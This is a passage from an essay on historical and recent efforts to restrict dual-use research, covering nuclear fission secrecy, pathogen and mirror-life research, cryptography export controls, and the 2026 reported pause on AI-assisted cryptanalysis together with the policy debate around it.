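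On 22 April the French team published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them warned the British government, and three German physicists wrote to their education ministry and War Office. According to Weart, the paper set off official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. The Columbia group gave up withholding its own results and published them too.

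Only the groups at Columbia and in Paris were doing this kind of experiment at the time, yet they got the same result within weeks of each other because both had started looking for it after hearing about fission. Having few capable groups therefore gave little protection against independent discovery. It did make an agreement conceivable, since Szilard needed only one more group to agree.

### The papers that stayed secret, and the silence that gave them away

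When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but most American physicists kept publishing. Szilard withheld a February 1940 paper in which he calculated that a nuclear reactor would probably work. He also suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, since they had not yet made their names.

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. In spring 1940 Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few, which made graphite suitable. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, came to agree with Szilard, and Fermi complied. Later that year German physicists made their own measurements and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to the rare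 hydrogen isotope deuterium but never obtained enough of it.

This is the best evidence in either field that withholding a result hindered a hostile programme. But it worked only because the Germans made a measurement error, and a correct measurement would have cut the delay to months. The secrecy also misled allies. The French physicists who escaped to England had already committed themselves to deuterium, and the British followed their lead. Even with a graphite reactor, Germany would have needed large plants to extract plutonium for a bomb, so the Americans may have blocked a route that Germany could not have completed in time.

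Louis Turner of Princeton had meanwhile predicted that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay his paper. But in June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley published a paper describing the first step of the same process, because they had not noticed its connection with fission. A rule that relied on authors to recognise dangerous results would not have stopped them.

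The protests that followed, some from Britain, helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was asking journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. The committee released harmless papers and showed sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish these later with their original dates, so their authors would still get credit. Within weeks he had stopped publication of sensitive American fission research, without government involvement. The Americans kept doing the research and limited only what others could read, which is the kind of restriction that suits a leader in the race model.

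Outsiders could notice when physicists stopped publishing. During the war, TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little unclassified research remained. The Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak had published a paper there in 1940 on the spontaneous fission of uranium. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, says the paper was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists. In early 1942 Flerov looked for responses and found none. He also noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies were already sending reports from Britain, so his letter was only one of the reasons for the Soviet programme. Still, rivals can infer from a sudden silence where to look, which raises their chance of finding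 the result.

### Bomb designs and bomb materials

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 replaced voluntary secrecy with law. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covered information about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, even if a private citizen had worked it out. People call such information "born secret" because the law classifies it from the moment it exists.

The best-known test of this rule came in 1979. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. In March a federal judge forbade publication at the government's request. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine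 published the article in November. The court order had kept the information out of print for about half a year, and by going to court the government had revealed that Morland was largely right. The next country to claim a hydrogen bomb test was India, in 1998, so a lack of this information does not seem to have been what kept other states from building one.

Keeping designs secret gave limited protection in other cases too. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested an atomic bomb only four years after the United States. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a plausible design in about three years.

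Getting the material is harder. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes reactors or enrichment plants that other countries have a fair chance of detecting. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites and tracks fissile material. Almost all countries without nuclear weapons have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids them to acquire any.

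However, secrecy and control of material overlap. In spring 1940, physicists made and withheld three of the discoveries that Weart lists as the main ones behind the bomb, and all three concerned material: that carbon works as a moderator, that reactors can make plutonium, and that enough uranium-235 could be separated for an explosion. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for its weapons programme. Secrecy about production methods has therefore probably mattered more than secrecy about bomb designs. Even so, secrecy seems to have delayed countries by years at most, while control of material has helped hold many back for decades.

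### Asilomar and bird flu

Biologists have paused experiments more often than they have hidden results. In 1974 a group of American researchers asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. They worried mainly about accidents. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed to resume the work, with stricter precautions for more hazardous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the world's biomedical research, turned this approach into guidelines.

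Soviet scientists carried out recombinant DNA experiments during the pause on such work. The Soviet Union also ran a secret biological weapons programme for about two decades after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. The Soviets had their own plans and were not taking up work that the Americans had dropped, so this was not displacement, but the pause did not restrain the most dangerous user of the technique.

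The guidelines have lasted almost fifty years, probably because they allowed most research to go ahead. In an August draft policy, NIH (2026) proposed replacing them with rules for all biological hazards and reducing bureaucracy for low-risk work.

Publication became the main issue in 2005, when scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. The government's biosecurity advisory board voted unanimously for publication. The philosophers Evans, Selgelid and Simpson note in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (2022) that the editor of *Science* said he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it.

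In 2011 two teams modified the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for human influenza. The natural virus rarely infects people, but about half of those with recorded infections have died. The U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals leave out key details of the methods. In January 2012 influenza researchers also agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they did not resume until about a year later. Meanwhile the teams revised their papers and argued further for their value to public health, and in 2012 the board withdrew its objection.

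The board could only advise, so the authors and editors would have made the final decision whatever it recommended. In 2016 it noted that the government had no authority to order cuts in papers it neither owned nor controlled. It also found that nobody had yet managed to limit unclassified results to people who needed them. Sharing with vetted readers had worked for Breit's committee, but that committee dealt with one small field on the eve of war. The H5N1 dispute delayed two papers by some months, and nobody is known to have tried to misuse them, so it is weak evidence on whether restriction reduces misuse. It is also uncertain how dangerous the modified strains were, because they were less deadly to ferrets than the fatality figures for human infections would suggest.

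Evans and colleagues describe another case in which withholding had a clear purpose and end point. Researchers found what seemed to be a new botulinum toxin with no known antitoxin, and agreed to keep its genetic sequence private until someone found one. They published the sequence in June 2015, after learning that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin. Few cases are as simple as this one, where defenders needed only an antitoxin and could tell when they had it.

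### Horsepox and American funding rules

In 2014 the US government stopped funding some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or virulent. The pause covered influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, and lasted until 2017, when a framework for reviewing individual projects replaced it.

In 2017, scientists at the University of Alberta announced they had built the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered by mail. They published the work in January 2018. Critics said it could serve as a guide to making smallpox. Defenders replied that other scientists had already built poliovirus from scratch in 2002, so the work added little risk. The American pause on gain-of-function research could not have stopped the experiment, because it did not cover poxviruses and applied only to federal money, whereas this team worked in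 Canada with funding from a private company.

Companies that sell synthetic DNA may be a better place to intervene, because they can check orders for dangerous sequences. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* lists deadlines that the National Institutes of Health announced in November 2026. By July 2027, federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that comply with a national screening policy, and from October 2027 the same will apply to machines that make DNA in the laboratory. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend the system to other buyers.

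The Trump administration has gone from reviewing risky experiments to refusing to fund them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, an updated oversight policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. Reason (2025) reported in September that the White House had missed the deadline. The replacement policy, whose seven prohibited outcomes are mentioned above, is dated 20 July 2026.

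Researchers must now state in writing whether a proposed project could produce one of those outcomes. If it could, a single independent board reviews the project, normally within 90 days. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project poses no such risk. The U.S. Government also refuses to fund life-science research in "countries of concern". This avoids supporting that research but gives up some influence over it, because a funder can impose safety conditions on the laboratories it pays.

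US officials paused 40 pathogen research projects in 2025. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reported that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials also stopped some antibody research. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy aimed to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argued for funding safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research.

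The policy gave funding agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and gives universities until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* says the paused projects will stay paused until the National Institutes of Health sets its own requirements. The policy is too new for anyone to know whether it prevents accidents or misuse. Its clearest effect so far has been to stop some research, including studies that critics consider fairly safe.

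### Mirror life

Scientists have also asked one another not to create mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Most biological molecules have a handedness, and all known life uses the same versions. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite versions. Immune systems, antibiotics and natural predators might fail to stop it, so it could spread through people, crops and wildlife. In December 2024 an international group set out these risks in *Science*. *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026), the proceedings of an American workshop, shows that the article led to further discussion of what researchers should and should not build. The new American policy prohibits federal funding for making mirror organisms.

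Researchers at Tianjin University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-wrote the *Science* article. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe now agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria. But the newsletter SNS, in *How Close Is Mirror Life Really?* (2026), reports that Ting Zhu, who works in China, was the only leading researcher in the field not to sign a joint call in *Nature* for a moratorium.

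Institutions outside the United States have mostly responded with advice. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while Britain's main public research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research with potential for misuse. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a British biosecurity expert, was disappointed that major institutions had not imposed an immediate moratorium. WHO (2026) warned in a February Q&A that mirror genomes and mirror proteins could be key steps towards a mirror organism. According to 虎嗅网, no government had banned the research by law as of September.

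So far the appeal appears to be working. BBC Science Focus reported no known attempts to create a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019. But restraint is easy in this case, because most experts see little benefit in mirror bacteria and nobody would lose a product or a military advantage by leaving them alone. Restraint will be harder with the enabling steps, since mirror molecules that the body breaks down slowly could make useful drugs.

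Mirror life also shows that research can be restricted without secrecy. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that secrecy would be infeasible, because the materials and skills are available worldwide, and destabilising, because rivals would suspect each other. It recommends transparency and cooperation, particularly with China. Unlike Szilard, who wanted to keep results from Germany, the scientists opposing mirror life want every country to understand why it should not proceed.

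### The case for and against censorship

Opponents of censorship value open science for its own sake and for the medicine and technology it produces. They say that outside control leads researchers to duplicate work and keeps them from building on one another's results. Even the threat of censorship can discourage useful research.

Evans and colleagues accept that these costs are real but deny that they always outweigh the danger. If a laboratory found an easy way to make a pathogen as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox, they think a government could justifiably limit the method to people developing protection against it. They would not leave this decision to researchers and journals, because researchers may lack the classified information they need to judge a threat, and both gain from publication.

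Government censorship of dual-use research also carries risks. A regulator gets little credit for a discovery it allowed but much blame for a disaster it failed to prevent, so it has reason to exaggerate harms and undervalue benefits. Governments can also call research dangerous when it is only inconvenient. In 2003, officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to suppress data on climate change. If researchers cannot predict what a regulator will object to, they will avoid harmless projects as well as dangerous ones.

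Part of the philosophers' remedy is to make the board that judges research independent of the agency that funds it. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health funded gain-of-function research and also coordinated the advisory board, and in 2014 it dismissed the board's original members as the controversy was growing. The philosophers also borrow a test from American free-speech law. They would allow the most intrusive restrictions only when these serve a compelling interest, cover no more than necessary, and are the mildest that would work.

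Evans and colleagues limit what counts as a danger. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon argued in 1972 that a state may ban instructions for making bombs but not speeches in favour of revolution, even if both lead to violence. He reasoned that citizens who want to govern themselves can accept a ban on a tool for killing, but cannot let the state decide which opinions might persuade them. Evans and colleagues put recipes for a pandemic in the same category as bomb instructions. They consider it unreasonable for someone to object because they want such a weapon for political ends.

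Three practical objections remain. A determined scientist can publish online, rivals in countries with laxer rules may publish first, and as private research spreads, a government may have no point at which it can review everything. Evans and colleagues answer that even imperfect containment may be worth having if a leak could kill billions of people. They add that secret science can be productive, and that governments could confine the most dangerous experiments to a few laboratories. In 2014 the biologist Richard Ebright proposed cutting the number of American high-containment laboratories from about 1,500 to between 25 and 50.

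The reply about imperfect containment is persuasive when a leak would be catastrophic and censorship does little to help a worse actor. It doesn't address the risk that a careless rival gains the lead because others have stopped. The philosophers suggest that scientists who lose credit to foreign competitors could be compensated with salaries, resources or unusual problems to work on, but a competitor with lower safety standards would still be ahead.

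### How far the comparison with AI holds

The table compares the conditions that made restraint easier or harder.

| Condition | Fission, 1939–40 | Pathogen research | Mirror bacteria | AI training methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups able to do the work | Two, for the key experiment of early 1939 | Many laboratories worldwide | None yet | Many companies and universities in several countries |
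| Main physical obstacle | Uranium, a moderator and very large plants | Samples or synthetic DNA, and safe laboratories | Years of work on the components | Computing power, which also serves harmless uses |
| Commercial value | Expected from nuclear power | Some, through vaccines and drugs | Little | Large and immediate |
| What a rule can name | Particular measurements and processes | Particular outcomes | One kind of organism | The whole method, with no separate harmful part |

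AI methods differ from fission most clearly in how quickly someone can use a result. Turner's prediction about plutonium was useless without a reactor. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that as ideas become easier to generate, physical testing holds science back, and that fields where computers can check results may advance faster. A group that hears of a new training method can often try it on a small model with equipment it already has. Physical obstacles therefore reinforce secrecy about AI methods less than they did in nuclear physics.

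Computing power is the nearest equivalent to fissile material, since training the largest models takes a great deal of it. But the same chips can train harmful and harmless models, and better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. An inspector therefore learns much less about the likely danger from finding a data centre than from finding highly enriched uranium.

Commercial value makes research harder to stop but can make results easier to keep secret. Joliot-Curie feared losing funding for nuclear power if he didn't publish, and Szilard thought young physicists should be paid for their silence. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from an unpublished method by using it in its own products. This suggests that developers would more readily agree to withhold methods than to stop developing them. However, a company that sells access to a model also shows rivals that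 something works, which Flerov had to infer from missing papers.

The comparison with biology is closest for narrow AI results, such as a tool mainly useful for designing pathogens, because few people lose much if its developers withhold it. Developers of general training methods have far more to lose by stopping than the scientists who agreed not to make mirror bacteria, so their agreement is weak evidence that competing AI companies would stop.

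## Cryptography from the 1970s to the research pause of 2026

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them, and cryptanalysis studies how to break those protections. Both need little more than skilled people and computers, so governments trying to limit them have had no material like uranium or virus samples to control. In that respect, cryptography is more like AI methods than nuclear physics or biology is.

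The main US agency involved is the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. From the 1970s to the 1990s it mostly tried to slow the spread of strong encryption, because foreign governments that used it would be harder to spy on. In 2026 its concern is AI that can find ways to break encryption. Opponents of the new restrictions often cite the old ones, but those limited research that would have helped everyone with something to protect. Publishing a way to break existing encryption instead helps attackers until the owners of vulnerable systems replace it.

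### The NSA and academic researchers in the 1970s

Before the mid-1970s, few people outside intelligence agencies and a handful of companies worked on cryptography. That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published *New Directions in Cryptography*. In older systems, the sender and receiver need the same secret key and must find a safe way to share it. Diffie and Hellman proposed giving each person a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and a private key, which only they can use to decrypt those messages. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a practical way to do this, now called RSA. Its security depends on how hard it is to recover two large prime numbers from their product.

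In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published much of this work. He warned that publishing cryptography papers, or presenting them at international conferences, could break arms export rules. The letter had no legal force, and the NSA said he had acted on his own. MIT nevertheless stopped mailing out the RSA paper, which thousands of *Scientific American* readers had requested. Some copies were already in circulation, and MIT sent out the requested ones in December, after its lawyers had looked into the matter. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two students' work for them. Stanford's lawyer had advised this because a long court case could ruin a young researcher's career.

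The NSA also tried to influence research through funding. It told the National Science Foundation, which paid for much of the academic work, that only the NSA had authority to fund cryptography. The foundation's lawyers found no law giving the NSA that authority, but the foundation agreed to let it comment on proposals. In 1980 the foundation told Adleman that it would not fund the cryptographic part of his research because the NSA wanted to. He protested, fearing that NSA money would come with secrecy requirements, and the foundation agreed to fund the work after all.

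Patent law gave the government a stronger tool. In 1978 it put secrecy orders on two applications for encryption devices, one of them from George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It lifted both within months, after bad publicity. The same year, Justice Department lawyers concluded that using the arms rules to censor researchers' own ideas would be unconstitutional.

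### Voluntary review before publication

By 1979 the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, was looking for an arrangement that researchers would accept. In February 1981 a study group under the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended a system in which authors could send the NSA their papers before publication and the agency could ask for changes. An author who disagreed could ask an advisory committee for its opinion but remained free to publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought such restraints were unnecessary and would harm research.

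Some researchers sent in papers, and the open field kept growing. In 1989 Xerox gave the NSA a paper on fast encryption software by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But an outside reviewer already had a copy and passed it to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on the internet. As in the unilateralist's curse, the person with a copy who was most eager to publish made the decision.

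Academic cryptographers had less reason to keep quiet than the physicists of 1940, because they generally thought that businesses and private citizens needed encryption.

### Discoveries that stayed secret

British government mathematicians had found public-key encryption before Diffie and Hellman. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, described the idea in a secret report in 1970 but did not know how to carry it out. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a method in 1973 that was essentially RSA, and Malcolm Williamson soon found the method of agreeing on a key that Diffie and Hellman later published. GCHQ made little use of this work, partly because computers were too slow. It made the work public in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

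In about 1974, IBM researchers designing the cipher that became the American standard discovered differential cryptanalysis, which breaks a cipher by tracing how small changes in a message alter the encrypted result. They strengthened their cipher against the technique, which stayed secret until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it in about 1990. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explained in 1994 that the company had kept the technique secret after talking to the NSA, because it would work against many other ciphers.

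| Discovery | Found in secret | Found openly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years |
| RSA | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | Under 4 years |
| Public exchange of keys | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 to 3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, about 1974 | Biham and Shamir, about 1990 | About 16 years |

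These gaps show how long secrecy can last in a field with few open researchers. They don't show how long it kept the knowledge from hostile governments, which could have made the same discoveries and hidden them. The table also leaves out anything still secret. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the last American codebreaking successes with detailed public records date from the Second World War. The known cases may therefore make secrecy look less durable than it is.

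Keeping the attack secret also hurt defenders. A Japanese telephone company published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, and Biham and Shamir's technique broke it. FEAL's designers might have made it stronger if they had known about the technique. The NSA, however, benefited from weak foreign ciphers.

### Export rules and the Bernstein case

In the early 1990s American law still treated encryption software as a weapon, and companies generally needed a licence to export products with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a determined attacker could try them all. Netscape sold a web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found the key to a message from the weaker version in eight days, using the spare time of about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

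The rules treated a method differently depending on how people shared it. The government allowed exports of a printed book on cryptography but refused permission to export a disk containing its source code. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, asked in 1992 whether he could publish an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department at first classed his paper and his code as munitions. After he sued in 1995, it said it had not meant to restrict the paper but continued to restrict the code.

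A federal judge ruled for Bernstein on free-speech grounds, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed. The appeals court then withdrew that ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed the rules to let people publish most encryption source code online if they notified the government. Bernstein's case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on whether the original restrictions were lawful.

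Some work had moved abroad by then. Eric Young and Tim Hudson wrote a free encryption library in Australia, outside the reach of American export law, and it became the basis of OpenSSL, which much of the web came to use. The rules also left software less secure. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the weak export-grade keys, because programmers had never removed support for them.

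The government also tried to preserve its access in other ways. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, recalls the Clipper chip of 1993, encryption hardware for which the government would have held spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the Clinton administration eventually dropped the plan. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA had secretly influenced a standard for generating keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian standards, withdrew that standard. Both episodes help explain why many cryptographers distrust the NSA's proposals to limit research, although neither involved such a limit.

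The export rules kept weak encryption in many products for much of a decade, although people often call them a failure because strong encryption spread anyway. The weak encryption may have been valuable to the NSA, but only people with access to classified records could say how valuable.

### The HAWK attack of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break RSA and most other signature systems if anyone builds a large enough one. It was a candidate in a NIST competition and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's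 keys. Doubling the length of the keys would restore their strength but remove much of HAWK's appeal.

The researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in this branch of cryptography. Most of the human help was advice on how to keep track of ideas and which software to use. The model also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but the attack does not threaten the full version. The model found the main idea in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking the method.

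Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, shared advance copies with the government and industry, and then published both attacks. This was an easy decision by Shevlane and Dafoe's standards. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so attackers had nothing to break, and the competition exists to find such flaws before anyone relies on a candidate. Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw in a system already in use, and said that universities, governments and companies would have to answer that question together.

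### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

That situation had arisen by the autumn at the latest. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Because the mathematics itself is at fault, fixing a bug in the code would not remove them. The companies had reported them to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

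VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the government and the companies had been in talks since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had said they were advancing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to VandeHei, they had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause this work.

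The fullest account of the pauses is a Reuters story published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed people said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. They said Google had practically stopped in November, and one said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October.

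On 30 November, during its reported pause, Anthropic published AI-assisted research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the new standards meant to resist quantum computers. The pause can't have stopped all publication on cryptography. Outside experts found the results interesting but no threat to systems in use, and the companies say the results are unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses.

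On 2 December, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office publicly warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers. The agency listed several encryption methods for them to find and remove, but did not say that anyone had weakened them. Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in supporting the move. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, who said he was surprised because such warnings from the NSA are rare.

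Three days later, the joint statement confirmed that the warning had referred to findings by OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They planned to finish moving their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than originally intended.

### The proposed rules and the NSA's response

Reuters' sources also described rules that the NSA was considering and had shared with the companies. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would see any significant finding in AI-assisted codebreaking first, and companies would limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be legally binding, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

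A clearance rule would go further than the voluntary review of 1981, under which anyone could do the research and authors could publish over the NSA's objections. The reported proposals would bar people without clearance from some of the work. One of the sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own results.

On 8 December, the NSA responded that it was protecting the companies from foreign spies and, "contrary to reports", was not slowing advances in technology (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). But it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

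| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in deployed cryptography | The two companies' joint statement |
| The findings pose no immediate, widespread threat | Three government bodies |
| The companies are withholding their methods and exact timelines | The joint statement |
| The NSA asked for a pause | Unnamed sources; the NSA has not confirmed it |
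| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused | Reuters' two unnamed sources; VandeHei says it is unclear whether all did |
| Anthropic's pause began in October | One unnamed source |
| The NSA is considering clearances, a first look and limits on users | Two unnamed sources |
| The weaknesses concern elliptic curves, a common basis for encryption on the web | Press reports and outside experts' inferences; no official confirmation |

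Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the reports some indirect support when he said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how sensitive cryptography work proceeds and "who sees what when". He did not say that OpenAI had stopped its own work.

### New limits on Claude's users

On 8 December, Anthropic changed its usage policy to forbid customers from using Claude to build new attacks on widely used cryptography (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption*). The terms, quoted in part in Grubbs (2026, *Un cri de cœur chiffré*), also forbid using Claude to solve the mathematical problems on which that cryptography depends, and they apply even to customers in Anthropic's programme for verified security professionals. Anthropic said that it did not mean to stop people from adding encryption to an app or finding bugs in cryptographic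 code.

TechSpot's *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to crack encryption* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that safeguards had to keep pace with the models' growing skill in mathematics and cryptography. The company accepted that the new filters might block permitted work, including designing new cryptography and researching number theory. It estimated that the filters would affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models.

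The filter is formally a deployment decision, but it also restricts research for cryptographers who use Claude as a research tool. The percentage of sessions affected is a poor measure of how much research the filter will affect. Cryptographers make up a tiny share of Claude's users, so a filter could block a large part of their work and still affect very few sessions.

Other companies may go further. Grubbs reports that on the same day Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested that only government institutions and national laboratories might be allowed to use some dangerous AI capabilities, including breaking encryption.

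### The case for restricting the work

VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. China couldn't steal an attack that the companies had never developed. Secrecy alone gives weaker protection, because spies may get past it, as Soviet spies did during the Manhattan Project. The risk of theft is therefore a reason to stop the research itself, which Breit's committee never asked physicists to do.

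The other main reason is that replacing cryptography takes years. An executive order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange, until 2031 to move them to post-quantum digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish the transition. Until an organisation has made the change, anyone who learns of a serious weakness in its old cryptography could exploit it.

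Delay may also protect messages already sent. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now, hoping to read it later. Moving to better encryption protects only new messages, so the best hope for old ones is that their encryption isn't broken until their contents no longer matter.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, adds the AI-specific risk that a state able to break encryption might enter AI companies' systems and steal their models. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks a pause at the three leading companies would gain between a few months and a year or two. He supports the pause if the consequences of breaking encryption would be bad enough.

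### The case against, and replies

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, distinguishes disclosing discoveries carefully from slowing down research. In Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, she supports coordinating with security agencies and allowing time to prepare defences before disclosure. But she thinks that nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories, and that people should trust encryption only after it has survived determined attempts to break it. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in the field, though many cryptographers without such an interest share her view.

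OpenAI and Anthropic cited Goldwasser in their joint statement to argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In the same statement, they said they had restricted access to their findings and would not publish their methods. These positions are compatible under Goldwasser's distinction, because withholding an attack does not prevent anyone else from looking for one. Anthropic's new policy is harder to reconcile with her view, because it stops customers from using the company's models for the kind of research that Anthropic and OpenAI had defended three days earlier.

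Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do whatever research Americans could not, and that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". Mowshowitz replies that governments have restricted some mathematics for decades and that in practice they can largely stop this kind of work. Their disagreement is partly about duration. The export rules delayed the use of strong encryption in many products, though they did not keep it from foreigners permanently. Soghoian is probably right that a monopoly would not last, but Mowshowitz can accept this and still think a year's delay worthwhile.

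One of Reuters' sources argued that even a short pause loses valuable time. The source said this one had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If Anthropic's cryptography work really stood still, two months would be about two-thirds of that lead. The company could make up some of the lost time quickly, since its general models presumably kept improving during the pause. But as Mowshowitz points out, that is also a danger, because whoever resumed the search might then find several weaknesses at once.

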